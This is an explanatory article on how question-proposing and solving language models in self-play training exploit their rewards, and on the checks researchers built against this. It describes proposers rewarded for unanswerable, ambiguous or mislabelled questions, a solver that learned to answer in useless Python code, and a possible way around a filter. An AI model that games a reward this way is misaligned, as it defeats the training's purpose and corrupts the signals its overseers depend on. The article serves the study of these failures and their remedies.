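# Reward Hacking in Self-Play Between Question-Proposing and Solving Language Models, and the Checks Used Against It

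## How does a language model train on questions it writes for itself?

Self-play is a training method in which a system improves by playing against itself. Game-playing programs have used it since the 1950s. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by giving one model two different roles. As the *proposer* it writes a question, and as the *solver* it tries to answer that question. A training program marks the answers, and both roles learn from the marks. People don't have to write the questions, but this also means the model trains on questions that nobody has checked.

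### Learning from marked answers

The model learns by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. This is easiest with language models when their answers can be checked. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training methods, gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model works through the addition and puts its final number in a box. A short script extracts the number and compares it with 77, and the reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For programming questions, the script runs the model's code on a few inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.

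The 77 in this example is the *reference answer*, which the training program uses to mark the solver's attempts. It is correct, but the script only compares numbers, so if someone had typed 78 by mistake, the training program would have rewarded every attempt that gave 78.

A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a question, including the model's reasoning and any tools it uses. The training program collects several rollouts for each question, scores them, and adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. It repeats this, sometimes hundreds of times on the same questions. The score depends only on the final answer, so nobody has to write worked solutions for the model to copy.

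The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each training step, its R1-Zero model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over the run, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek marked the reasoning questions with fixed rules rather than a second neural network, because its researchers had found that neural markers were prone to *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

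DeepSeek's rule for turning marks into adjustments was GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. GRPO compares attempts at the same question with one another. Each rollout gets a score, its *advantage*:

advantage = (this rollout's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the model more likely to produce the right rollouts and less likely to produce the wrong ones.

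If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. A question's *solve rate* is the share of the solver's attempts that match the reference answer. The question is therefore useful to GRPO only if its solve rate is above 0 and below 1.

### Why the questions ran short

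This training needs questions with answers attached, and hard ones require experts, who are slow and expensive. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, warn that building large, high-quality sets may soon become unsustainable. They also raise a more speculative worry, that questions set by humans may have little to teach a system that has surpassed humans. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) similarly argues that the abilities of today's models are limited by the number and difficulty of the prompts people write.

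The shortage is worse for *search agents*, language models that answer by issuing search queries over several turns and reading the results. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, note that a demonstration written for an agent with one set of tools may be useless to an agent with another. Several groups have trained models without reference answers by grading them in some other way, but Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, observe that someone still has to supply good questions, which become the new bottleneck.

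A second reason follows from the GRPO arithmetic. As the model improves, more of the questions in a fixed set reach a solve rate of 1 and stop teaching it anything. Lu and colleagues saw something like this when they froze the proposer and trained only the solver. The solver's reward climbed to about 0.9 and levelled off, while its scores on two outside tests rose and then fell. Training the solver alone raised the model's average score across seven question-answering benchmarks from 41.5 to 44.2 out of 100, while training both roles raised it to 49.5. So it seems to matter that the proposer learns too, and keeps finding questions that the improving solver does not yet always get right.

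### One round of the loop

Search Self-play is a good system to follow through a full round because Lu and colleagues, who built it, published the prompts and several complete examples. It uses a single model, which acts as proposer or solver depending on the prompt it receives.

The round starts when the training program draws an answer from a list that Lu and colleagues compiled from public training sets. In one of their examples, the answer is Castle Drogo, a country house in Devon. The proposer's prompt contains this answer and the number of searches that the question should require, in this case three. Under the prompt's rules, the question must rest on facts that the model finds by searching, must not give the answer away, must be impossible to answer from general knowledge, and must have only one right answer. The prompt also includes a suggested method, which is to work backwards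 from the answer, one linking fact at a time.

So the model runs three searches, each returning the three best-matching passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The first links the castle to its architect, Edwin Lutyens. The second links Lutyens to the garden designer Gertrude Jekyll and finds Hestercombe House, where the two laid out a garden. The third looks for more about Hestercombe. The model then writes its question, which asks for the twentieth-century castle in Devon whose architect also created the Edwardian garden at Hestercombe with Jekyll.

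Filters then discard questions that are empty, are very short or contain the answer. A further check tests each remaining question against the documents the proposer found.

If the question isn't filtered out, the same model receives it again under the solver's prompt, without the answer or the proposer's search results. In the published example, the solver looks up who worked with Jekyll at Hestercombe, finds Lutyens, looks up castles by Lutyens in Devon, and answers "Castle Drogo". The solver used two searches, although the proposer's prompt specified a question that needs three, so the proposer doesn't always follow its instructions. A language model acting as judge then compares the solver's answer with the reference answer, allowing for differences in wording, and marks it right or wrong.

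The solver makes several attempts at each question and earns a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The proposer earns one minus the solve rate. If four of five attempts succeed, the proposer earns 0.2, and if only one succeeds, it earns 0.8. This is a *zero-sum reward*, meaning that the proposer gains exactly what the solver loses. The proposer earns the same for a failure whatever its cause, even if the question was bad.

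The last step is to update the model. For the solver, Lu and colleagues use a slightly simplified GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the four successful attempts get +0.2 each and the failed one gets −0.8. The proposer wrote only one question for this answer, so there is no group to compare that question with.

Search Self-play trains the proposer with REINFORCE, a rule from 1992. REINFORCE takes a single rollout, which here is the proposer's reasoning, queries and final question, and makes everything the model wrote in it more likely, in proportion to the reward. A question that earns 0.8 is reinforced four times as strongly as one that earns 0.2, and a question that earns nothing leaves the model unchanged. Many versions first subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average of recent rewards, because single rollouts are noisy, but Search Self-play uses the plain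 reward.

Lu and colleagues trained the proposer with REINFORCE instead of GRPO, mostly to save computation. With GRPO for both roles, the proposer has to write several questions for every answer, and the solver has to attempt each question several times. When they tested this, the average benchmark score rose from 49.5 to 50.9, but the time spent generating rollouts rose from 83 to 504 seconds per step.

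Other groups use different setups. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) start the proposer and the solver as copies of one model and train them separately, using forms of REINFORCE for both. The steps are much the same in every setup. The proposer writes questions, the solver attempts them, the attempts are marked, and both roles are updated before the next round.

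### Where the reference answer comes from

Self-play systems mark answers in very different ways, and a mark of 1 is only as reliable as the reference answer it is based on.

Search Self-play chooses the answer in advance and has the proposer build a question around it. If the chosen answer is Castle Drogo, for example, it is a real place, but it may not be the correct answer to the question the proposer writes. A similar method takes the answer from a document. According to the survey of methods in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a system named SPICE generates both the question and the reference answer from a text. This gives the answer a written source, though the source may be wrong and the model may misread it.

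A more reliable option is to compute the answer. Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2025, showed that a single model could improve at both coding and mathematics by proposing and solving its own programming tasks, with no human-written questions. In the simplest of these tasks, the proposer writes a short program and an input for it. The computer runs the program, and the output becomes the reference answer. The solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. The proposer can hardly attach a wrong answer, because it doesn't supply the answer. A reward that the training program computes against an outside source of truth, as it does here, is called a *grounded reward*.

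Bailey and colleagues use no reference answer. Their proposer writes statements in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and their solver writes proofs. The Lean compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. A statement may have many valid proofs, and the compiler can check any of them without an example to compare it with.

Then there is voting. For arithmetic and algebra, Chen and colleagues have the solver answer each question several times, and they treat the most common answer as the reference answer. Every attempt that agrees with the majority earns 1. This may look like a strange thing to do. Why not ask the proposer for the solution, since it wrote the question? Chen and colleagues considered that and saw no reason to trust the proposer over the solver, because both start out as the same model and are equally prone to error. (For programming questions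 they do let the proposer write five tests, on the grounds that testing a program is easier than writing one. The tests still come from the same model.)

A *self-consistency reward* is given when an answer agrees with the model's other answers, without checking it against an outside source of truth. If the model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, that mistake becomes the reference answer, and training punishes the attempts that avoided it. Even so, voting can work. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on problems with linear equations. A comparison run with a reward for formatting reached 55.3% on the equations, so much of that gain may not come from voting. The comparison run reached only 82.6% on multiplication, so voting seems to account for most of the gain there.

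### How a question differs from a position in Go

Self-play became well known largely through board games. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. A version in which one player sets tasks for the other also dates from 2017, and OpenAI later applied it to robots that handle objects. It's natural to hope that the same method will work for language.

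In board games such as chess and Go, however, legal moves lead only to legal positions, and the rules determine who won when the game ends. A player tries to put the opponent in a losing position, but that position will still be legal. A program can therefore play a million games against itself without anyone checking them, and every result will be correct.

No rule does this for a question in ordinary language. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same contrast, noting that language tasks often have no well-defined environment and no reliable way to verify an answer automatically. A grammatical English question can be about a castle that nobody built. The question about Castle Drogo has one right answer because Lutyens designed only one castle in Devon. If he had designed two, the same question would have two right answers. A *faulty question*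 is unanswerable, has several right answers, or carries a wrong reference answer, and one usually can't tell from the wording alone.

Programs and formal proofs are closer to Go in this respect, since a computer can check whether a program runs or a proof holds. That may be why so much of the research has focused on them. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and found it concentrated in areas where answers can be checked automatically, with little work on open-ended tasks. Search questions fall between these two groups. A judge can compare their short factual answers with a reference answer, but the rules of the game don't ensure that the questions are fair. When a Go program plays itself, the side that loses played worse, but a solver may score zero because of its own mistake or because of a bad question, and the training program records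 the same score in both cases.

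## Why does a zero-sum reward pay the proposer for faulty questions?

A zero-sum reward gives the proposer 1 minus the solve rate, so the reward is highest when none of the solver's attempts match the reference answer. A very hard question can achieve this, but so can a question with no answer, which is much easier to write. Lu and colleagues concede that without a further check Search Self-play is "easily hacked", because the proposer can keep writing incorrect questions that the solver will never get right.

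Rewarding the proposer when the solver fails is meant to make the proposer write harder questions as the solver improves. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) describes another search system that rewards its proposer this way, and its questions did grow harder over training. But that proposer has to build its questions from a graph of linked facts, which, according to the paper, makes unanswerable questions less likely.

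### How much a faulty question pays

A small model shows the size of the temptation. It is this reference's own and comes from none of the papers.

Suppose the proposer can write two sorts of question. The solver gets a sound question right with probability s. On a faulty question, it happens to match the reference answer with probability e. On average the sound question pays 1 − s and the faulty one pays 1 − e, so the faulty one pays more by

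(1 − e) − (1 − s) = s − e

Let e be 0.05. If the solver gets 40% of sound questions right, the proposer's average reward is 0.60 for a sound question and 0.95 for a faulty one, a difference of 0.35. If the solver improves to 80%, the reward for a sound question falls to 0.20 while the reward for a faulty one stays at 0.95, so the difference grows to 0.75. Training is meant to improve the solver, but that improvement also strengthens the proposer's incentive to write faulty questions.

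REINFORCE strengthens each question in proportion to its reward, so the proposer can come to produce more faulty questions without planning to. Suppose one question in ten is faulty by accident, and let s be the solver's success rate on sound questions. Faulty questions then receive about 15% of all the reinforcement when s is 0.4, and about 35% when s is 0.8. As a result, the next round tends to start with a larger share of faulty questions.

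The model simplifies by treating s and e as fixed. In practice, s varies because the proposer can also write harder sound questions. A sound question that the solver gets right one time in twenty earns the same reward as the faulty one, but it is harder to write. The proposer must find a chain of facts that leads to a single answer and that a good solver still usually gets wrong, whereas carelessness is enough to produce a faulty question. The value of e also varies, depending on what is wrong with the question.

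### Four kinds of faulty question

The questions below are invented. They use the facts that Edwin Lutyens designed Castle Drogo and that he created the Edwardian garden at Hestercombe with Gertrude Jekyll.

| Fault | Question | Reference answer | A sensible reply that scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | Which castle in Devon did Gertrude Jekyll design? | Castle Drogo | She designed gardens, not castles |
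| Wrong reference answer | Who was the architect of Castle Drogo? | Gertrude Jekyll | Edwin Lutyens |
| Several right answers | Who created the Edwardian garden at Hestercombe? | Gertrude Jekyll | Edwin Lutyens |
| Too little information | Which castle did the same architect design? | Castle Drogo | Which architect? |

A faulty question starts to do harm when a few of the solver's attempts match its reference answer. If none match, the solver learns nothing, and the question only wastes some computing time.

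Suppose that one attempt in 16 guesses Castle Drogo in reply to the question about Jekyll's castle. The average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the guess has an advantage of about +3.9, and each of the other attempts about −0.3. No attempt in a group of 16 can have a larger advantage. GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly, even when they are lucky guesses like this one.

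When a question has a false premise, the update favours accepting the premise over checking it. When a question gives too little information, the update favours guessing over pointing out that something is missing. A wrong reference answer trains the solver to repeat the error. It may also train a search agent to rely less on its documents, since attempts that read them correctly answer Lutyens and score 0. A question with several right answers does less damage. Jekyll did create the garden, so the solver learns nothing false, only an arbitrary preference for one right name over another. One faulty question probably has little effect on a model, but a proposer that gets more reward for these questions will write many of them.

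The faults also differ in how much reward they earn the proposer. When the premise is false or information is missing, the solver will rarely match the reference answer, so e is low and the zero-sum reward is high. When a question has two equally good answers, e is around 0.5, so the question earns more than a sound one only once the solver gets more than half of the sound ones right. The reward for a question with a wrong reference answer is harder to predict, because if the same model plays both roles, the solver may share the proposer's mistake and often match the wrong answer.

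### Unsolvable mazes

Researchers dealt with impossible tasks in self-play before they applied it to language models. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two versions of one agent, named Alice and Bob, in simulated worlds. Alice sets a task by doing it. She might walk through a maze and switch off a light, and Bob must then undo what she did or, in worlds that the program can reset, repeat it. Apart from a scaling constant, the rewards are

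Bob's reward = −(Bob's time)

Alice's reward = the larger of 0 and (Bob's time − Alice's time)

If Bob fails, the program counts his time as the time left in the episode after Alice's turn. In an 80-step episode, if Alice takes 10 steps on a task that Bob then fails, her reward is 70 − 10 = 60. If she takes 30 steps, her reward is only 50 − 30 = 20. Alice therefore gets the most reward from the quickest task that Bob can't yet complete.

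Alice can hardly set an impossible task, because she has just shown that it can be done. This is why Sukhbaatar and colleagues restrict the method to environments that Bob can reverse or the program can reset. A proposer that writes a question around a chosen answer hasn't shown that the question can be solved, because it started with the answer and never had to work it out from the question.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, study "unsupervised environment design", their name for automatically generating training worlds to suit the agent that is learning. In their main experiment, a designer program places an agent, a goal and some blocks on a grid, and the agent has to find the goal while seeing only the squares near it. One obvious reward for the designer is the zero-sum one, the negative of the agent's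 score. It encourages the designer to wall off the goal, and training with it did produce some mazes whose goals no agent could reach.

Much the same happened with a simulated hopping robot, where the designer could apply forces to the joints. Dennis and colleagues limited the strength of the designer at first and relaxed the limit over 300 rounds of training. The hostile designer then drove the robot's reward to zero, and it stayed there.

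Their remedy, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which works on the designer's side. The agent that the training is meant to improve is the protagonist. The designer's reward is the *regret*:

regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

In an unsolvable maze both agents score 0, so the designer's reward is also 0. To get a higher reward, the designer has to build a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, or can't solve as well. Agents also score higher for reaching the goal quickly, so the easiest such maze gives the designer the highest reward. As the protagonist catches up, the designer has to build harder mazes.

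Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on difficult mazes designed by people, which the agents hadn't seen in training. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials and agents trained against a hostile designer in 10%. On another, called Maze, the figures were 18% and 0%. Agents trained on random layouts solved neither.

A question proposer could also be rewarded by regret, which would remove most of the reward for questions whose reference answers no solver can match. But matching a reference answer doesn't prove that the answer is correct, whereas reaching a goal proves that the goal is reachable. A question with a wrong reference answer therefore has high regret if the antagonist makes the same mistake as the proposer and the protagonist doesn't.

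Luck can also inflate regret. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compute regret from the antagonist's best attempt and the protagonist's average. This makes sense in a maze, where one success shows that the maze can be solved. But if the antagonist gets 16 attempts at the small model's faulty question, with e at 0.05, at least one will match 56% of the time, so the question earns an average regret of about 0.51 even though both agents can only guess.

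### Paying for middling difficulty

Another remedy needs only one solver and rewards the proposer only when the solve rate is above 0 and below 1. In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues keep the reward of 1 minus the solve rate but replace it with 0 at those two values. *CompassPlay* (2026) calls this a common reward for difficulty. The reward is highest at the lowest solve rate above zero, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task the solver gets right once and 0.5 for a task it gets right four times.

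The reward that Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use for mathematics questions does peak in the middle:

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

Here p is the share of the solver's answers that agree with its most common answer, because R-Zero takes the reference answer from a majority vote. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) restates the formula and notes that the reward is highest when that share is one half. A share of 0.7 gives a reward of 0.6, and full agreement gives zero. R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for near-copies of the same question.

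The proposer should aim for questions on which about half of the solver's attempts are marked correct, because GRPO learns from the contrast between attempts. When marks are either 0 or 1, their variance is p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of attempts marked 1, and this is largest when p is one half.

This sort of reward seems to change what proposers write. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), the proposer gets zero reward for a difficult question if the solver's pass rate falls below a threshold. Without outside texts, the proposer began with harder questions and drifted towards moderate ones, and the paper names the zero reward as the likely cause. R-Zero's results are also encouraging. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks before training, 45.0 after training on questions from an untrained proposer, and 49.9 after training on questions from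 a proposer trained with this sort of reward.

Huang and colleagues add a filter that keeps a question only if between 3 and 7 of the solver's 10 answers agree. They argue that very low agreement often means the question is ambiguous or badly posed. Removing the filter lowered the mathematics average from 49.1 to 47.4 and the general reasoning average from 31.2 to 26.7. But the filter also removes sound questions that are too easy or too hard, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from faulty ones.

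The small model can be extended to compare the rules. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each question and the proposer fixes the reference answer in advance. The average payments are then:

| Question | Chance of a match | Zero-sum reward | Absolute Zero's rule | Reward that peaks at ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, weaker solver | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Sound, stronger solver | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
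| Faulty, matched only by luck | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Two equally good answers | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Both remedies remove most of the reward for a question whose reference answer the solver can match only by luck. Under Absolute Zero's rule, such a question still receives 0.29 on average, because a single lucky match in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875. That average is higher than the reward for a sound question once the solver is strong. This hardly matters in Absolute Zero, which gets its reference answers by running programs, but it would matter if someone used the rule for questions in ordinary language.

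The bottom row shows a problem with the reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half. Suppose the question is who created the garden at Hestercombe, and the reference answer is Jekyll. If four of the eight attempts say Jekyll and four say Lutyens, the solve rate is one half and the proposer gets the maximum reward of 1. The average reward is 0.73 because the attempts don't always split evenly, but this is still higher than the reward for either sound question.

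R-Zero's vote doesn't help here, because the most common answer gets about half the votes whether it is Jekyll or Lutyens. A five-five split also passes the filter. GRPO has the most contrast between answers marked right and wrong when they are evenly split, so it trains the solver heavily to answer Jekyll rather than Lutyens.

*CasePlay* (2026) found evidence that a solve rate of one half doesn't guarantee a good question. It examined multiple-choice questions that SPICE, which writes questions from documents, had produced from medical case reports. It took only those that the solver got right exactly half the time and had a model score their quality. Of these, 31.3% scored 0.6 or less. Training on a random sample of the questions raised the average on seven benchmarks from 63.1 to 63.5, and training on a sample that had scored above 0.6 raised it to 64.3. The scoring covered the use of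 clinical clues, the depth of reasoning and the plausibility of the wrong options, but not correctness, so 31.3% isn't the share of faulty questions.

A solve rate of one half may not be the best target even when the answers are reliable. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) replaced Absolute Zero's reward with one that peaks at that rate, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They suspect that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of the system. They tested the change in only one system, with fairly small models.

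### Adding a score for quality

All these rewards depend on the solve rate, which requires something to mark the solver's answers against. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* applies the zero-sum idea to open-ended requests, which have no reference answer. It scores each response with a reward model, a neural network that predicts how much people would like the response. The solver tries to raise its score, and the proposer earns the negative of the solver's average score. Kuba and colleagues at Meta call this version LSP-Zero. They also penalise both roles for moving too far from the original model, partly to stop the proposer from writing meaningless text that gets bad responses.

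In some runs the game still decayed into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". In their example, the solver learned under one reward model to answer most requests in Python code, even when code was clearly useless. So they changed the reward at least as much because of the solver's reward hacking as because of the proposer's.

Kuba and colleagues added a quality score from 0 to 7, which the original model awards by checking seven criteria. Two require the request to have an identifiable task and to be clear, specific and well structured. The other five are about the response, for example whether it answers the core of the question and whether the user will probably like its style. The solver receives this score on top of its usual reward, and the proposer receives the average over the solver's responses. Since both roles gain from a high score, the game is no longer zero-sum,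 and the proposer has some reason to write requests that the solver can answer well. Kuba and colleagues found that they could then continue training more or less indefinitely.

They tested both versions on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using GPT-4o to compare the trained model's responses with the original's on AlpacaEval, a set of user requests. The original would win a third of the time against itself, with the rest split between ties and losses. LSP-Zero won 40.1% and the version with the quality score won 40.6%, a difference too small to settle much about which is better. Both were close to the 40.9% from ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts.

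A second experiment showed a clearer difference between LSP-Zero and the version with the quality score. Kuba and colleagues started from the model that had reached 40.9% and continued with self-play. LSP-Zero lowered the win rate slightly, to 40.0%, and the other version raised it to 43.1%. The largest gain was on conversational, open-ended requests, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. Performance fell on another group of requests, typical of what people ask chatbots.

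The proposer also wrote some requests that nobody could fulfil. After 1,000 rounds of training, it asked for steps to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500 rounds, it asked for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell, with a compiler, in under 1,000 characters. The solver called each task extremely hard "if not impossible", then attempted it. Its submarine plan gave the pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times that at sea level, when the true figure is about 11 times. The submarine request is clear, specific and well structured, so it could earn both points for a request. None of the seven criteria covers whether the request is possible or whether the response is true.

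## How does Search Self-play test a question against the evidence its proposer found?

Search Self-play keeps the zero-sum reward but tests each question before the solver attempts it. A language model answers the question using only the passages that the proposer's searches returned, and the training program discards the question if this answer doesn't match the reference answer. This test is the *evidence check*. Lu and colleagues, who presented the system at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, call it RAG verification. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means having a model answer from documents placed in its prompt.

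The check in Search Self-play is based on the idea that if a question is correct and the searches behind it were useful, the search results should already contain enough information to answer it. If the proposer makes up a question about a castle that never existed, its search results are unlikely to lead to the reference answer.

### Choosing the answer

Each round starts from a fixed list of 50,000 answers. Lu and colleagues sampled them from the training sets of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two public collections of questions, and from the data released with ARPO, a method for training agents. About 26% of the answers are people, 13% are times or dates, and 9% are places. Lu and colleagues kept the answers but dropped the original questions, so the system writes its own. Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SearchMaster* that a fixed list limits what the proposer can ask about.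 In the search system they describe, the proposer starts from a document instead.

An answer can be ambiguous without its question. In one published example, the answer is "George Smith". The proposer's first search found a politician, a historian and an artist with that name, and the proposer chose the politician, who was from Alberta, Canada.

At each training step, the program draws 256 answers, and the proposer writes one question for each. A run lasts 150 to 200 steps, or about 38,000 to 51,000 draws, so a typical answer is drawn about once.

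### Working backwards to a question

The proposer's prompt contains instructions for working backwards from the answer. The proposer first chooses something closely connected to the answer, such as a person or an event, and searches for information that links the two. From the results it picks a "preceding fact" that would lead someone who looked it up to the answer. That fact becomes the new target, and the proposer repeats the process until the chain is long enough.

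In the Castle Drogo round, the model could already name Edwin Lutyens as the architect from its training, so the first of its three searches combined his name with the castle's. All three results were passages from the castle's Wikipedia article, and one names Lutyens as the architect.

The second search returned two passages about Gertrude Jekyll and one about the garden at Hestercombe. The third returned three passages about Hestercombe, which included the fact that Lutyens also designed the orangery there, now a listed building. The proposer mentioned the orangery in the finished question as an extra clue to the garden.

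The program next filters out questions that are empty or very short, or that contain the answer, before it spends computing time on the evidence check. A fourth filter rejects any question the proposer wrote without searching, because there would be no documents to check it against. The Castle Drogo question passes all four filters. The rule against containing the answer is probably easy to get around. Castle Drogo's owner chose the site because he believed it had belonged to a medieval ancestor, Drogo de Teigne. A question asking for the castle named after Drogo de Teigne would give away most of the answer without containing the words "Castle Drogo".

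### Answering from the proposer's documents

The training program now collects every search result from the proposer's rollout. For Castle Drogo there are nine passages, including at least one duplicate, because the second and third searches both found the passage about the garden. The program adds four unrelated documents from other rollouts in the same batch, which makes it harder for the proposer to game the check. The checking model receives the question and all this material but has no search tool. Its prompt calls for at most 50 words of reasoning, followed by an answer.

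The published example omits this step, but its passages show what the checking model has to do. It must find the Hestercombe passage, which names Lutyens as Jekyll's partner, and the Castle Drogo passage, which names him as the architect of a castle in Devon, then combine the two and ignore the rest. Lu and colleagues show the result for another question, about a pathologist who helped found the National Cancer Institute and became a Companion of the Order of Canada. The checking model answered "Dr. Will Boyd", which was the reference answer, so the question passed.

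The judge that marks the solver's attempts also marks this answer. It accepts extra detail that doesn't conflict with the reference answer.

If the question passes, the solver receives it without the documents and has to search for the evidence. In the published attempt at the Castle Drogo question, the solver's second search returned the passage about the castle and two passages about the Devon County War Memorial in Exeter, which Lutyens also designed. The memorial isn't a castle, so the question still had only one right answer.

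### The objective and its constraint

Lu and colleagues write the whole game as one formula with a condition attached:

min over u, max over v: E[ r(A(ρ), a\*) ]

subject to: E[ r(A(σ), a\*) ] = 1

| Symbol | Meaning | In the Castle Drogo round |
|---|---|---|
| D | The list of 50,000 answers | Includes "Castle Drogo" |
| a\* | The reference answer, drawn from D | Castle Drogo |
| u | The model under the proposer's prompt | Receives the answer and the number 3 |
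| v | The model in the role of solver | Receives the question |
| τ | The proposer's rollout, which u produces from a\* | Its reasoning, three searches and a question |
| Q(τ) | The question taken from that rollout | Which castle in Devon...? |
| O(τ) | All the search results in that rollout | Nine passages |
| ρ | A rollout that v produces from Q(τ), with search | Two searches, then an answer |
| σ | A rollout that v produces from Q(τ) and O(τ), without search | An answer based on the nine passages |
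| A( ) | The final answer taken from a rollout | "Castle Drogo", for ρ |
| r | 1 if the judge finds that the answer matches a\*, otherwise 0 | 1, for ρ |
| E | The average over all these draws | |

The first line describes the zero-sum game. The average inside the brackets is the solver's success rate when it has to search. Training adjusts the solver to raise that rate and the proposer to lower it. Because u and v are the same network with different prompts, both adjustments change the same parameters.

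The second line is the evidence check. Both lines compare an answer to Q(τ) with the reference answer, but ρ comes from searching and σ comes from reading O(τ). The formula doesn't include the four unrelated documents, which Lu and colleagues added when they built the system.

An average of 1 would mean that the checking model answers every question correctly every time. A training program can't guarantee this, so it approximates the condition by taking one answer per question from the checking model and keeping only the questions answered correctly. A question that the checking model would get right only some of the time can therefore pass or fail by luck.

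### Why the game becomes partly cooperative

With the zero-sum reward alone, the proposer gains whenever the solver fails. The evidence check removes that gain unless a reader can first answer the question from the documents the proposer found. The proposer therefore has to find the necessary facts through its searches and write a question that those facts answer. Lu and colleagues describe this as cooperation, since the proposer and the solver both do well when the solver can answer from the documents. The two compete when the solver has to answer without being given them.

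The proposer therefore does best with a question that is easy to answer from the documents and hard to answer without them. Most of the difficulty has to come from finding the evidence, because if the evidence is hard to interpret, the checking model may fail to answer the question, and it then never reaches the solver. The Castle Drogo question is a good example. Anyone with the two key passages can answer it in a few seconds, but a solver without them has to work out what to look for.

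This is close to PAIRED, the maze-building method in which the designer earns the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. When a question passes the evidence check, the checking model has scored 1 and the solver's average score is its solve rate. The difference is 1 minus the solve rate, which is what the proposer earns. But PAIRED's antagonist has to solve the same maze as the protagonist, while the checking model has an easier task than the solver because it starts with the documents.

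### Why filter instead of adding a second reward?

The proposer could instead receive one reward when the solver fails and another when the checking model succeeds. Lu and colleagues found that training for both goals together was inefficient. They say this is because the competition is useful only if the question is completely correct, since otherwise the proposer can go back to reward hacking.

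The small model from the previous section helps to show the problem. Suppose that a sound question always passes the check and earns a bonus w, and that a faulty question always fails it. The solver gets sound questions right with probability s and matches the reference answer of faulty ones with probability e. The average rewards are then

sound question: 1 − s + w

faulty question: 1 − e

A sound question earns more than a faulty one only if w is greater than s − e. Suppose e is again 0.05 and w is 0.5. When the solver gets 40% of sound questions right, a sound question earns 1.10 and a faulty one earns 0.95, so the bonus works. When the solver improves to 80%, a sound question earns only 0.70, while a faulty one still earns 0.95. A larger bonus would prevent this, but it would also weaken the incentive to write hard questions. With w at 2, a question the solver always gets right would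 earn 2.0, and one it gets right 40% of the time would earn 2.6.

Lu and colleagues therefore use *rejection sampling*, which means generating candidates and keeping only those that pass a test. The evidence check works as a gate, and a question that fails it earns the proposer nothing, however badly the solver would have done. A reward of zero leaves the model unchanged, so the proposer isn't punished for a rejected question either. (When Lu and colleagues tried a small penalty instead, training collapsed.)

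The proposer can still learn from the check, because REINFORCE strengthens only the rollouts whose questions passed. In Lu and colleagues' runs, the share of questions passing rose from near zero to about 50% by the end of training. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, which reproduced the system, found a similar increase when it gave a 7-billion-parameter search agent the same 10,000 starting answers before and after Search Self-play training. The share of the agent's attempts that produced a question passing the filters rose from 22.3% to 55.4%.

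### Filling the batch and running the check

In the reproduction, only 8.3% of questions passed the evidence check early in training. At that rate, a batch of 256 answers would produce about 21 usable questions, which is too few for a stable update.

Lu and colleagues fill the gaps with earlier questions that passed. The program stores these in a buffer and empties it every ten steps, so that the solver doesn't practise the same questions for too long. This method averaged 48.7 across the benchmarks, the highest of the four they tried. The next best, which never emptied the buffer, averaged 44.4.

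The solver then makes five attempts at each question for its GRPO update, or 1,280 attempts for a full batch, while the proposer's REINFORCE update uses a single rollout. Both updates exclude the text of the search results so that the model doesn't learn to imitate text it didn't write. Any response that breaks the required format receives zero reward.

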